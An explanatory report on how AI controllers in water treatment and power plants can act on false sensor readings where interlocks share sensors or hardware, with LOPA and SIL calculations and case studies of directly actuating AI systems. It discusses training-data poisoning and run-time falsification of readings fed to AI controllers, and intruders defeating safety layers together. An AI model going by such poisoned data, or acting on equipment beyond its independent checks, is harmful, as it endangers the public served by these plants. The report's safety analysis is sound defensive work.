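# False sensor data and missing safety interlocks in AI-controlled water and power systems

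## How do sensors, controllers and interlocks keep a plant safe?

Water treatment works and power grids run on operational technology, the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. Sensors measure conditions, and controllers compare the measurements with the operators' targets and operate pumps, valves and circuit breakers to correct any difference. For decades, most of these controllers have followed fixed programs. Utilities and their suppliers are now adding artificial intelligence (AI), mostly models that learn from recorded plant data, and some of these models run close to the equipment.

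An AI system may send commands to a pump or breaker based on false readings, in a plant where no separate device can stop it. The readings may be false because a sensor has worn out or because someone has tampered with them. Plants have long guarded against bad commands with interlocks, which are devices or pieces of logic that block or stop an action when a set condition arises, whatever the controller commands. How much protection an interlock gives depends on what it measures and what it runs on.

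### Once around a control loop

A small plant might add chlorine to drinking water to kill bacteria. A little of the chlorine must stay in the water to protect it on the way to the tap, and operators call this amount the residual. A probe in the treated water measures the residual in milligrams per litre (mg/L) and sends the value to a controller, most often as an electric current between 4 and 20 milliamperes.

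The controller is usually a programmable logic controller, or PLC. Mehta, in *America's Sewer Systems are Surprisingly Vulnerable to Cyber Attacks*, describes PLCs as small industrial computers that take in sensor data and carry out basic commands, such as starting a pump or adding disinfectant. The PLC in the dosing plant holds a target called the set point, say 0.5 mg/L. It subtracts the reading from the set point and uses the difference to speed up or slow down the dosing pump. The chlorine mixes into the water, which then flows past the probe for the next reading. Engineers call this feedback control. *Monitoring, water treatment and drinking-water*, a guidance chapter from New Zealand's water regulator, Taumata Arowai, reduces it to a few steps: measure, correct, wait to see whether the error goes away, and repeat.

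The waiting matters, since water takes time to travel from the pump to the probe. A controller that corrects too hard will overshoot and then over-correct the other way, and Taumata Arowai warns that the swings can grow until tanks overflow or equipment fails. Engineers tame them by tuning three numbers, or gains. If *e* is the set point minus the reading, then

pump speed = P × *e* + I × (the sum of *e* over time) + D × (the rate of change of *e*)

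The first term responds to the present error, the second to error that has persisted, and the third to error that is growing or shrinking. The second term keeps changing the pump speed until *e* reaches zero, which happens when the reading equals the set point, even if the actual chlorine level does not.

Many plants also measure the flow of water, so that the dosing pump can adjust before an error shows up at the probe. A guide from Washington State describes a system with two wells, which yield 45 and 75 gallons a minute and can run alone or together. A dosing pump set for both wells would give 2.7 times the intended dose whenever the smaller well ran alone. A flow meter on the shared pipe prevents this by keeping the pump's output in proportion to the flow. The New Jersey Administrative Code requires plants to pace their chemical feeders by flow or residual.

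A supervisory system, often called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), sits above the PLC, collects data from many sites and shows it to operators. The 2023 guide to operational technology security from NIST, the US standards institute, describes a control centre that polls its field devices at intervals such as 5 or 60 seconds and sends them new set points as needed. The PLC handles second-by-second control between polls.

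### The same loop on a power grid

A grid has to produce electricity at the moment customers use it. In the United States, grid frequency should stay at 60 cycles a second, but it falls when generation is below demand and rises when generation is above it. *Reliability Primer* (2024), by staff of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), describes several controls that maintain this balance. Each large turbine has a governor, which senses the speed of the shaft and adjusts the steam within a fraction of a second. Automatic generation control adjusts the output of many generators from a central location. Operators in control rooms schedule generation and monitor the load on the lines. Their software relies on state estimation, which computes the condition of the whole system from many imperfect measurements.

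Protective relays disconnect faulty parts of a power grid. When a tree touches a line, for example, current surges along a path it should not take. Instruments measure the line's current and voltage, and a relay uses these measurements to detect the fault and trip a circuit breaker, which disconnects the line. Batteries keep the equipment working if the power fails. If the fault is still there after a set time, backup relays cut off a larger section of the grid. None of this needs approval from the control room. NIST notes that devices such as relays mostly have local programming that lets them act without central instructions.

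### Control and safety are separate jobs

The relay and the governor illustrate the division between safety and control systems found throughout plant engineering. The basic process control system keeps a plant at its intended operating point. In the dosing plant, it consists of the probe, the PLC and the pump. A safety instrumented system is a separate set of sensors, logic and shut-off devices that brings the plant to a safe state when a measurement crosses a fixed threshold.

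In a 2025 podcast episode, Ed Marszal of the safety consultancy Kenexis uses an oil-industry furnace to show how differently control and safety systems behave. The furnace heats fluid as it flows through tubes. If the flow stops, the tubes can overheat and burst. The control system can turn the burner down to a minimum flame, so that production resumes easily once the flow returns. The safety system cuts off the fuel altogether, and operators then have to purge and relight the furnace, which is slow.

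Designers have to choose the safe state carefully. Switching off the chlorine pump ends an overdose, but if the main pump keeps running, undisinfected water goes out to customers, so a proper shutdown would stop both. The choice is harder on a power grid, because disconnecting equipment to protect it can leave people without power.

NIST reports that engineers historically built safety instrumented systems with no connection to the rest of the control system. Some newer products combine safety and control functions or let them exchange data, but the safety part must still meet the international standard IEC 61511. Full safety instrumented systems are typical of chemical plants, refineries and nuclear sites. State rules for water treatment often call for individual interlocks on the chemical feed instead of a full system.

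### Mechanical, hardwired and programmed interlocks

A mechanical interlock works through the physical action of its parts, without software. If the pressure in a water main drops, suction can draw chlorine solution out of its tank even when the dosing pump is off. The New Jersey Administrative Code therefore requires the chemical line to have an anti-siphon valve, which breaks the vacuum, and to loop above the highest level of the storage tank.

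A hardwired interlock uses fixed electrical connections. The same code requires an electrical link between each chemical feeder and the well or service pump. With a suitable circuit, the feeder has power only while the water pump does, so it cannot keep injecting chlorine into a pipe of standing water, even if the PLC commands it to run at full speed. Mechanical and hardwired devices are both called physical interlocks, and they do not depend on the controller's software.

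This wiring does not prevent an overdose while water is flowing. The New Hampshire Department of Environmental Services' *Safety Criteria for Chemical Additive(s) Proposal* (2005) partly addresses this by requiring at least two safeguards against overfeeding in systems that add a chemical continuously. The shared pump circuit, a flow-measuring device that can cut the pump's power, and a continuous analyser for the chemical with its own disconnect each count as one. The rule does not specify whether that analyser may also be the one that controls the dose. If it may, a single false reading could both cause an overdose and keep the safeguard from detecting it.

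A programmed interlock is logic inside a controller. Draft wording from 2022 by the standards body NSF, for pools and other recreational water, has the automated controller disable the chemical feed when a reading stays outside its set range for longer than the manufacturer's overfeed time limit. This inexpensive check catches some real failures, such as a probe stuck at zero, because the reading would stay out of range however much the controller dosed. It would not trip if the probe stuck at a normal value, even with too much chlorine in the water. Because the logic runs on the controller itself, a fault or an intruder that alters the controller's program could also remove the interlock.

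### Layers from control to emergency response

Engineers do not expect any one of these devices to work every time, so they put several in series. IEC 61511 shows them as layers around the process. The table lists the layers as Kenexis describes them and what each might mean for the dosing plant.

| Layer | Typical contents | In the dosing plant |
|---|---|---|
| Control and monitoring | Basic process control system, operator supervision | The PLC holds the residual at its set point |
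| Prevention | Relief valves, alarms that an operator answers, safety instrumented systems | A high-chlorine alarm, interlocks on the dosing pump |
| Mitigation | Equipment that makes a release smaller once it has begun | A valve that holds overdosed water in the tank |
| Plant emergency response | The site's own emergency team | Staff drain the tank and flush the pipes |
| Community emergency response | Local or state services | A warning not to drink the water |

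Protections drawn as separate rings may depend on the same equipment. In Marszal's furnace, a control system failure can cause the loss of flow. The same system runs the minimum-flame response and may also carry the alarm to the operator's screen, so one failure could start the accident and disable two of the defences against it. Engineers therefore call a safeguard an independent protection layer only if it still works when the initiating fault has occurred and the other safeguards have failed. IEC 61511 also allows a protective function in an ordinary control system to be credited with no more than a tenfold reduction in risk.

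### Where AI enters the loop

AI can take three roles in such a plant, and they differ in what stands between the model and the pump.

In the first role, the AI system advises an operator. It analyzes past records and recommends, for example, a higher set point after heavy rain, and a person decides. In the second, it chooses set points within limits. It writes a new target directly to the PLC, which accepts only values between, for instance, 0.4 and 1.0 mg/L and keeps running the loop as before. The third role is direct actuation, in which the AI system's output moves equipment without a person approving it, such as by setting the pump speed or opening the breaker. The last two roles are similar because an automatic set point also affects the pump without anyone's approval, but in the second role a fixed program with fixed limits still controls the pump.

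CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from nine security agencies in seven countries, makes a simpler distinction between passive systems, which make recommendations, and active ones, which directly influence control. It urges caution with active systems because problems can escalate before operators notice, and it advises plants to limit active control without a human in the loop. Most of the uses it lists are still passive, such as predicting when a machine will need maintenance. But it notes that some modern PLCs run small pre-trained models for tasks such as load balancing, and that vendors increasingly build AI into their devices.

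All three roles are vulnerable to false data. An operator who checks the model's advice against a screen may be looking at the same false reading the model used. Limits on the set point help only if the PLC's own probe is right. If the probe reads too low, the PLC will overdose the water even when the set point is reasonable. With direct actuation, even these partial checks can disappear, and the plant then depends on whatever interlocks it has.

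### Faults, falsified readings and poisoned training data

Most false readings are accidental. Instruments drift as dirt builds up on them, according to Taumata Arowai, and air bubbles can make clear water register as cloudy. During some storms, low atmospheric pressure sets off high-level alarms at reservoirs. The City of Santa Barbara's *Chlorine Residual Analyzer Issues*, a procedure for staff at a wastewater plant, covers analysers that help control the dose of sodium bisulfite used to remove chlorine before discharge. If an analyser malfunctions, the discharged water may violate the plant's permit, and chlorine is toxic to aquatic life.

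Run-time falsification means feeding false readings to a controller while it operates. It can have the same physical result as a sensor fault. Suppose dirt makes the chlorine probe read 0.3 mg/L too low. The PLC raises the dose until the probe reads 0.5 mg/L, but the water then contains 0.8 mg/L. If an intruder subtracts 0.3 mg/L from the signal of a clean probe, the water also ends up at 0.8 mg/L.

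Training-data poisoning means corrupting the recorded data used to build a controller or its model. It may happen months before any harm appears, and every live reading can be correct when the harm occurs, so cleaning and recalibrating the sensors would not reveal the poisoning. A conventional PLC with a fixed program is not exposed to this because it has no training data.

This report uses "sensor-data poisoning" for both kinds of tampering, a broader meaning than "poisoning" usually has in machine-learning security. NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks limits "poisoning" to the training stage and uses "evasion" for altered inputs that change a trained model's output. Run-time falsification is also broader than evasion, because it works even on a simple PLC that contains no model.

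Defences against faults do not necessarily work against tampering, even though the physical effects can be the same. Larger water plants often measure an important value with two identical instruments and raise an alarm when they disagree. Some use three, and Taumata Arowai explains in its guidance that the system then discards the odd one out and carries on with the two that agree. This works well when one probe gets dirty, but an intruder who can alter two of the three signals can make the system discard the correct one. The same guidance describes a cheaper backup of a different type, a plain switch mounted above the normal high-water mark that raises an alarm if the ultrasonic level meter fails. If the switch has its own wiring, falsifying the meter's signal does not affect it. If it were also wired to cut the pump's power, it would stop the tank overflowing whether the cause was dirt,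 an intruder or a badly trained model.

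## Why must an interlock have its own sensor?

Suppose a storage tank has a single level sensor, which feeds both the controller that fills the tank and the trip, an interlock that should shut the inlet valve when the level gets too high. If the sensor fails and reads low, the controller opens the valve to raise the level. The trip receives the same low reading and does nothing, so the tank overflows even though the controller and the trip logic both work correctly. The example comes from the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/IEC 61511-2* (2003), an unaltered Indian reprint of the guidance that accompanies IEC 61511.

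New Hampshire's rule on chemical feeds leaves room for the same arrangement. Engineers can estimate how much protection a plant loses that way.

### Rating a safeguard that is usually idle

A trip rarely has to act, so a fault in it can stay hidden until the trip is needed. Engineers therefore rate a trip by its probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it fails when it has to act. The inverse of the PFD is the risk reduction factor. A trip with a PFD of 0.01 fails on average once in 100 demands, so it reduces the risk by a factor of 100.

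The PFD depends heavily on testing. Suppose hidden faults arise in a trip 0.02 times a year, and staff test and repair it once a year. A fault that arises at a random moment will stay hidden for half a year on average, so the trip is out of action for about 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 of the time. More generally,

PFD ≈ (hidden faults per year × years between tests) ÷ 2

The estimate holds only if the equipment is tested as often as assumed. Marszal of Kenexis recalls a refinery whose consultants had assumed a full test of a shut-off valve every six months, although the plant shut down only once in four years. By the formula above, testing only at shutdowns would make the valve's PFD eight times higher. The refinery had double valves and could still meet its target.

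IEC 61511 sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels, or SILs. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2003), a reprint of the main part of the standard, gives these bands for functions that act only on demand:

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to below 0.1 | above 10, up to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to below 0.01 | above 100, up to 1,000 |
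| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to below 0.001 | above 1,000, up to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to below 0.0001 | above 10,000, up to 100,000 |

A safety integrity level (SIL) applies to the whole safety function, from the sensor through the logic to the valve or pump. A controller certified for SIL 3 does not provide a SIL 3 trip if its probe is unreliable. Kenexis attributes most of the failure probability to the sensors and final devices, and less to the logic.

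### Multiplying the layers

Layer of protection analysis, or LOPA, combines these probabilities. An analyst takes one chain of events at a time. The chain starts with an initiating event, such as a control fault, and ends in harm only if every safeguard fails:

harm per year = initiating events per year × PFD of layer 1 × PFD of layer 2 × …

The analyst then compares the result with the plant's tolerable risk, and adds or improves layers if it is too high. Some countries set numerical limits for fatal accidents that affect people outside the plant, according to Kenexis, while the United States lets the operating company set the target.

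The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. For two failures A and B, that means the probability of both is P(A) × P(B). In a common-cause failure, one cause disables several safeguards at once, so the failures are not independent and the true probability of them happening together can be far higher than the product.

In an example from the guidance in the Bureau of Indian Standards reprint, a well-built safety system with triplicated sensors has a risk reduction factor of about 3,300. The guidance calls it incorrect to multiply the factors of two such systems to get about ten million, because both could be affected by the same flawed specification, technician's mistake, frozen air line or lightning strike. It suggests pairing the first system with a much simpler one that has much less in common with it, made of a single switch, a relay and one final device. The simple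 system has a factor of only about 130, which gives the pair a theoretical total of about 430,000, though the guidance expects the real figure to be somewhat lower.

### A chlorine overdose, worked through

Suppose the dosing plant from the previous section has two safeguards against too much chlorine. An alarm signals an operator to stop the pump, and a trip cuts the pump's power. The utility will tolerate one overdose in 1,000 years, or 0.001 a year.

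The figures below are illustrative, although the first, that faults in the control loop start an overdose 0.1 times a year, follows an industry convention. Under IEC 61511, analysts may not assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than 10⁻⁵ times an hour. That is 0.088 times a year, which most companies round to 0.1. Marszal of Kenexis thinks this rate is pessimistic for hardware, since a plant with 100 control loops would have ten such failures every year. He accepts it because people also switch loops to manual, or alter them, without a formal review.

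Of the 0.1 faults a year, 0.04 come from the probe reading low and 0.06 from other causes, such as the controller's program or the pump's speed drive. The alarm, including the operator's response, fails 1 time in 10, and the trip fails 1 time in 100.

If the controller, the alarm and the trip each have their own probe, and the probes fail independently, the overdose rate is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year

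This is one overdose in 10,000 years, ten times better than the target.

Now suppose the alarm and the trip read the control probe. When that probe reads low, the controller raises the dose, and neither safeguard receives a high reading. Each one's PFD for this kind of fault is 1. The other faults still have to get past both safeguards:

0.04 × 1 × 1 + 0.06 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.04006 a year

With a shared probe, the plant would have an overdose about every 25 years, 400 times as often as with separate probes. This calculation adds the dangerous failure rate of the shared parts to the hazard rate from everything else, as the Bureau of Indian Standards guidance specifies for shared equipment whose failure would require the safety system to act. The shared parts' failure rate is so large here that the quality of the alarm and the trip hardly affects the result.

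Giving each device its own probe removes most of this risk, but perhaps not all of it. Three identical probes in the same water may collect the same dirt, or a technician may calibrate all of them against the same bad sample. Assume that 5% of probe faults affect all three:

0.04 × 0.05 + 0.098 × 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0021 a year

The first term, 0.002, is the common-cause part. The 0.098 in the second term is the rest of the original 0.1. Overdoses now happen about once in 480 years, so the plant misses its target by a factor of two even though it has three separate probes.

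The table adds two halfway arrangements, in which only one of the safeguards shares the control probe.

| Arrangement | Overdoses per year | About once in |
|---|---|---|
| Three probes, fully independent | 0.0001 | 10,000 years |
| Alarm shares the control probe, trip has its own | 0.00046 | 2,200 years |
| Three identical probes, 5% of faults hit all | 0.0021 | 480 years |
| Trip shares the control probe, alarm has its own | 0.0041 | 250 years |
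| Alarm and trip both share the control probe | 0.04 | 25 years |

If a utility can afford only one extra probe, the probe should go to the trip, the stronger of the two safeguards. But once common causes account for most of the overdose rate, improving the trip helps little. With three identical probes, making the trip ten times more reliable would lower the rate only from 0.0021 to 0.0020. Reducing the common-cause share from 5% to 1% would lower it to about 0.0005, which meets the target.

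The 5% is the weakest number in the example, and the result depends heavily on it. Even if common causes accounted for only 0.25% of probe faults, they would add 0.0001 a year, as much as the total for the ideal case.

The figure of 0.1 faults a year is also doubtful for an AI controller. It was developed for conventional control loops, and a learned model that sets the pump speed directly may fail more or less often. Fully independent safeguards leave some room for error in this figure. If the faults that do not come from the probe were ten times as frequent, at 0.6 a year, the overdose rate would be 0.64 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00064 a year, still within the target. With a shared probe, the plant would miss the target however well the model performed.

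### How much credit the control system can earn

IEC 61511 has rules that limit how freely analysts can multiply risk reduction factors. One rule caps the credit for the ordinary control system at a factor of 10. The 2003 edition required the factor to be below 10, and the second edition, from 2016, allows exactly 10. Derbyshire (2016), in *The long awaited IEC 61511 edition 2 and what it means*, describes the change as catching up with common practice. The second edition is still the one that the International Electrotechnical Commission sells in the series (IEC, 2026).

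SIL 1 starts just above a risk reduction factor of 10, so anyone who claims more than that for a control function is claiming a safety function and has to build, test and document it as one. In the dosing plant, the PLC can provide the alarm's factor of 10 but not the trip's factor of 100.

The 2016 edition also lets the analyst count at most two protective layers in the control system for one chain of events, and only one if a control fault starts the chain. Kenexis applies this to the furnace described earlier, whose control system includes the flow controller, a high-temperature alarm and the reduction to minimum flame. If a pump in the field breaks down, both the alarm and the flame reduction count. If the flow controller fails, only one of them can count, and the flame reduction probably does not qualify because it relies on the same flow sensor as the controller.

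Pure independence would allow only one use of the control system in each chain. Marszal, who sits on the US committee for the standard, says its members found that too restrictive. He defends the compromise with fault trees, diagrams that trace how combinations of part failures lead to an accident and count a shared part only once. In his analyses, two functions that share only the central processor can still reach a combined factor of 100, but not 1,000, because the shared processor limits them.

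When a control fault starts the overdose at the dosing plant, the utility therefore cannot count a programmed cut-off in the PLC towards the target in addition to the alarm. The cut-off may still be worth having.

Under the Bureau of Indian Standards guidance, an alarm can reduce the demands on a safety system only if it doesn't use the safety system's sensor or a control sensor whose failure would require that system to act. The alarm in the second row of the table doesn't meet this condition, so an analyst following the guidance would give it no credit for any fault and would record 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year, which is right at the limit of the target.

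### Separating the whole chain

A separate probe helps little if its signal passes through the same faulty equipment as the control signal. According to the guidance, plants usually have separate sensors, logic, wiring and final devices for control and safety.

A shared sensor is acceptable only if its self-checks catch enough of the dangerous faults and the safety system can still act in time. According to the guidance, this is difficult in practice even at SIL 1. With separate sensors, the plant can still copy the safety sensor's reading to the controller through an isolator, which stops faults from travelling back. Software can then compare the two readings and raise an alarm when they differ.

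Separate sensors can still share weaknesses. Marszal of Kenexis points out that two flow meters with separate connections to a pipe may clog at the same time, because the same fluid runs past both. Buying from two manufacturers helps guard against design and production defects. But an article on redundant sensors in the trade magazine PTQ's *Q2 2024 Issue* (2024) warns that instruments built on the same technology will respond alike to outside disturbances. It suggests measuring the same quantity in different ways. However, unfamiliar equipment can lead to more maintenance errors, and the IEC guidance accepts identical devices up to SIL 3 if designers deal with the common causes of failure.

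A backup processor does not make the logic independent. Many large control systems have a "hot standby" that takes over when the main processor fails. IEC 61511 does not count the two as independent, because they share circuitry and software and the standby takes over only if the system detects the failure. Independence is also harder to demonstrate in products that run control and safety on the same hardware.

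Wiring matters most for trips that work by switching power on, because a cut or disconnected wire can disable them without anyone noticing. The guidance therefore recommends separate cables and junction boxes. The 2016 edition dropped a rule requiring every field device to have its own wiring to the logic unit. Derbyshire expects this to make little difference, because reliability calculations have generally left that wiring out.

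The final device in the dosing plant is the pump. If its speed drive sticks at full output, a trip that sends a stop command through the same drive will fail too. A separate switch in the power supply would still stop the pump. For a shared valve, the guidance similarly advises that the safety system override the controller by removing power directly at the valve's actuator.

The standard still allows shared devices. It requires separation only as far as the safety system needs it to keep its integrity, which Kenexis describes as backpedalling within a single sentence. If the failure of a shared device would both upset the process and require the safety system to act, the plant must first show by analysis that the overall risk is acceptable. Marszal advises proving this numerically with a fault tree. *Analysis of a Complex Protection Scheme with Component Sharing between Protection Layers*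 takes this approach for a batch reactor, starting from an ordinary LOPA and then modelling the shared parts and common causes explicitly.

The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017), guidance from an industry group, gives five reasons for keeping the systems apart:

1. Fewer common-cause and systematic failures, so that control faults have less effect on the safety system.
2. Freedom to change, maintain and test the control system.
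3. Easier validation and assessment of the safety system.
4. Better access control and cybersecurity for the safety system.
5. Less analysis to show that both systems are properly designed and managed.

The arithmetic above covers only part of the first reason. The second reason could matter a great deal with AI, because control programs already change far more often than safety programs, and the gap would widen if a supplier regularly retrained the model. If the trip shared the model's hardware or data, it would be unclear after each new version whether the trip still worked.

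### When someone causes the failures on purpose

All the rates so far describe accidents. Multiplying 0.1 by 0.1 by 0.01 assumes that the control fault, the failed alarm and the failed trip coincide only by chance, which is rare, but an intruder can cause all three at the same time. Marszal of Kenexis observes that the random failures in a plant's hazard study can also be caused deliberately, and he urges plants to protect these studies because they describe how an accident could unfold.

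In the dosing plant, an attack that falsified all three readings would have the same effect as a shared probe. The 5% assumption would not apply, because the attacker decides how many probes to affect. The rate of harm would instead be

attacks per year × chance that an attack defeats the control loop and both safeguards

Failure records for probes and relays contain neither number. If the two numbers multiplied to just 0.001 a year, the result would be ten times the accident rate for fully independent probes and would by itself reach the maximum rate the utility tolerates.

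The failure-rate method already had a limit of this kind before anyone raised the issue of security. The Bureau of Indian Standards reprint distinguishes random hardware failures, whose rates engineers can predict, from systematic failures such as software errors, which it says cannot be quantified statistically because the events that lead to them are hard to predict. Deliberate attacks are even harder to predict, since the attacker can study the safeguards and adapt.

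Separation still makes an attack harder. Marszal argues that disabling a safety system alone generally achieves nothing, because the attacker must also upset the process through the control system. But this helps only if the attacker must break into each system separately. Three probes that report over one network, behind one password, count as separate in LOPA, yet one intruder may be able to compromise all three. A good SIL rating does not protect against attack either, as Cusimano and Gale (2018) stress in *Addressing the Security Requirements in Functional Safety Standard IEC 61511-1:2016*. They cite the 2017 Triton malware, which targeted a safety system in the Middle East.

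The 2016 edition of IEC 61511 requires a security risk assessment. The plant must list the devices the assessment covers, identify threats and weaknesses, and describe the possible consequences and their likelihood. It must also consider every stage from design to maintenance, decide what further risk reduction it needs, and record the measures it takes. Derbyshire found it unclear why the standard requires plants to identify threats but does not describe the security work required in later stages. Cusimano and Gale cite one later clause that requires the safety system's design to be resilient against the identified risks, but that clause only refers back to the assessment.

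The detail is in a separate series, IEC 62443, on the security of industrial control systems. A plant groups equipment with similar security needs into zones and treats the links between zones as conduits. It then assesses the risk to each zone and conduit and sets a target from four security levels. Marszal suggests that level 2 might be enough where an attack could cause a minor injury, and level 3 or 4 where it could kill several people. In a draft third edition of IEC 61508, the general standard from which IEC 61511 derives, the IEC also leaves malicious action to the security standards, apart from requirements in the hazard and risk analysis phase.

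Neither series provides the missing numbers. Cusimano and Gale argue that cyber risk can be assessed, and they break likelihood down into threats and vulnerabilities. But they acknowledge that no database records how often cyber events occur, so a team can rank attack scenarios against one another without giving each a dependable yearly rate. A security level grades the strength of the defences and has no agreed conversion into a PFD. A utility therefore cannot put "level 3" into the LOPA formula or confidently add an attack rate to its 0.0001.

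Marszal's method does not need a rate. A team reviews the existing hazard scenarios and checks whether a remote attacker could trigger the cause of each one and defeat every safeguard. If the attacker cannot reach one of the safeguards, such as a spring-loaded relief valve, a remote attack cannot complete the scenario. If the attacker could reach all of them, the plant adds a physical safeguard or raises the security level. In the dosing plant, an analyser with no network connection, wired directly to a switch in the pump's power supply, would pass this test, but a trip programmed into a networked PLC would fail it even if the trip had its own probe.

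The test covers only remote attacks. Cusimano and Gale attribute a significant share of attacks on industrial systems to authorised users and warn about contractors with high levels of access. Someone with a key to the pump room could bypass the switch by hand.

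## How do interlocks get lost when AI acts directly on equipment?

A utility can let an AI system control a pump without changing the pump's interlocks. In the dosing plant, the wired link between the chemical feeder and the water pump would still work. Google, the Japanese automation company Yokogawa and the South Korean water utility K-water have all let AI control equipment directly, and none describes removing an interlock to do so. CISA lists "safety-process bypasses" among the significant risks of AI in operational technology, but gives no example.

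There is better evidence that some plants have few interlocks to begin with, and that some have relied on an operator to catch errors that no device would. AI control can leave such a plant with less protection even though every device stays in place.

### Three systems that move equipment themselves

From 2016, an AI system recommended cooling settings for Google's data centres, and operators applied them. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes its successor, which sends commands directly to the cooling plant. Every five minutes, the system takes readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict the energy use and temperatures that would follow from different actions, and the system picks the action that uses the least energy within a set of safety constraints. It discards actions in which it has low confidence.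 The data centre's own control system then checks the command against a second set of constraints, and operators can return to conventional automation at any time. Google also kept the AI within a narrower operating range than it could have used, accepting smaller savings.

These checks, like the limits on a set point, could still pass a command based on a false temperature reading. Gamble and Gao do not mention separate sensors for the second check.

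Yokogawa (2022) reports a trial at a JSR chemical plant in Japan. For 35 days in January and February 2022, an AI system set valves on a distillation column, which separates liquids by their boiling points. Operators had worked these valves by hand because conventional feedback control could not manage them. The AI system learned on a simulator of the plant through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest score. Before letting it move the valves, the companies checked the model against past operating data, including periods when problems had occurred, and then ran it on live data while veteran operators judged its instructions.

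JSR kept its existing interlocks and planned how staff would respond if the AI system malfunctioned. The AI's commands passed through Yokogawa's ordinary control system, which runs some interlocks and works alongside emergency shut-off devices. The shut-off devices are probably the stronger protection, because the control system's interlocks run on equipment that also carries the AI's commands.

K-water has the largest deployment of the three. *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant* (Shin, 2025), a presentation by a K-water employee, describes models that analyse plant data every one to five minutes and control eight treatment processes. The models set how far inlet valves open, how fast mixers run, and the doses of chlorine, ozone and coagulant, a chemical that makes fine dirt clump together and settle out. The AI also switches pumps on and off, according to K-water's web page *AI Water Treatment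 Plant*.

Neither source describes an independent limit on these commands. Both are promotional, so the omission is weak evidence that no limit exists, and the plants may well have hardwired interlocks that the sources don't mention. But an outsider cannot tell from these accounts what would stop a bad dose.

### Plants with few interlocks to begin with

JSR's trial took place in an industry where interlocks and emergency shut-off devices are normal. Waterworks more often have a few individual interlocks, so a water utility that copied JSR's approach and relied on its existing interlocks could have much less protection than JSR had.

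In this case, the AI takes over from a fixed program whose worst behaviour engineers could work out in advance. It removes no interlocks, but the plant has no second system to catch a mistake.

A plant can also lose limits that exist only in its control program. The PLC in the dosing plant accepts set points between 0.4 and 1.0 mg/L, and it might also cap the pump speed. If the utility connects the AI system directly to the pump's speed drive, the AI's commands bypass the PLC and neither limit applies, even though both are still in the program. Google and JSR avoided this by sending the AI's commands through the existing control system.

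### Control and safety on shared hardware

The 61508 Association sorts plants into four designs according to how much equipment the basic process control system shares with the safety instrumented system.

| Design | What control and safety share | How common in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Air-gapped | Nothing. Controllers, networks and engineering workstations are separate and often come from different suppliers | Traditional |
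| Interfaced | A simple data link between the two controllers | Traditional |
| Integrated | A network, and sometimes the workstation that engineers use to change programs | Increasingly prevalent |
| Common | The controller itself, sometimes with separate processors inside it | Few |

The Association gives no percentages, and the mix may have changed since 2017.

The design determines how far into the safety system an AI system, or an intruder who has taken it over, could reach from the control side. In an air-gapped plant, there is no data path from the control side to the safety program. In an interfaced plant, the path is typically a serial link whose protocol does not let traffic from the wider network through. An integrated plant has a network path, which engineers have to close with firewalls. If the control and safety systems share a workstation, a password or similar protection normally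 prevents accidental changes to the safety program. In the common design, control and safety code may run on the same processor, and both sit in the same security zone.

Suppliers try to address this by building the two halves with different hardware and software, keeping their communications separate, and having an outside body certify the result. The Association accepts that the common design may have advantages in some circumstances, but warns that a plant may need significant extra technical and organisational measures. Certification would not ordinarily cover a learned model that the plant connects to the same network years later.

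Plants began combining control and safety systems before AI controllers arrived, but AI can make this riskier. An AI system may need new connections, some of them to the internet, and CISA warns that these can give attackers new ways in. Keeping safety functions on separate hardware would contain much of that added risk.

### The operator who used to check

The removal of human checks is the best-documented route, because companies advertise it as a benefit.

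Shin compares coagulant dosing at K-water before and after AI. Previously, operators tested the water in the plant's laboratory, compared the result with a reference table built from past data, set the dose by hand and checked the water again. Responding to a sudden change took more than 30 minutes. The AI system reads the water's temperature, acidity, cloudiness and electrical conductivity from online instruments, classifies the incoming water as one of ten types, predicts the right dose and adjusts the feed automatically.

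The old method was slow, but its laboratory test gave a second measurement from different equipment. If the online cloudiness meter had failed, an operator with a beaker of clear water would probably have noticed. K-water may still test samples in the laboratory, but a test done after dosing can catch a mistake only once the dose is already in the water.

In October 2024, staff from Tokyo's waterworks visited the Hwaseong plant, where K-water first tried the system. Tokyo Metropolitan Government's *A1-HRD 17th Meeting* (2025) records that human involvement in the AI-calculated chemical doses was minimal, although the plant still had 25 employees. Blue Dot Network's *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant*, a case study from an infrastructure certification scheme, credits the plant with a 78% gain in labour efficiency and praises the system for eliminating "reliance on manual intervention during crises",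 such as a surge of muddy water after heavy rain. A second measurement would be most useful during such a surge, when false readings are especially hard to tell from real ones because extreme values are plausible.

The people who remain may find the AI hard to check. *마키나락스, 수돗물 생산 현장에 생성형 AI 심는다* (이, 2026), a ZDNet Korea news report from June, says that K-water's operators could not easily see why the system made its decisions. K-water has hired MakinaRocks to add a language model and other tools that explain those decisions, on a network cut off from the internet. Explanations should help when the model has misjudged good data, but they help less when the data are false, because they show how the model got from a reading to a dose without testing the reading.

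A hazard study may not show that a safeguard has been lost. Suppose bad readings would push the chlorine dose too high 0.2 times a year, but operators' manual checks catch half of these cases in time. Overdoses then begin 0.1 times a year, which matches the rate analysts conventionally assume. If the utility stops the manual checks, that rate doubles to 0.2, and the rate of harm after all the safeguards also doubles. The study still shows 0.1 because nobody listed the manual checks as a safeguard.

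Operators also make mistakes, and K-water and Yokogawa both present AI control as a way to prevent them. If operators started more overdoses than they caught, removing them from the control loop would make the plant safer. Shin reports savings in chemicals, electricity and maintenance but no rates of dosing errors before and after AI control, so K-water's published results don't show whether the change made dosing safer.

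Google's experience shows why a human check may not last. According to Gamble and Gao, the data-centre operators found that carrying out the AI's recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and they asked for similar savings without the manual work. CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may also lose the ability to run equipment by hand, which would weaken manual operation as a fallback.

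### Running closer to the limits

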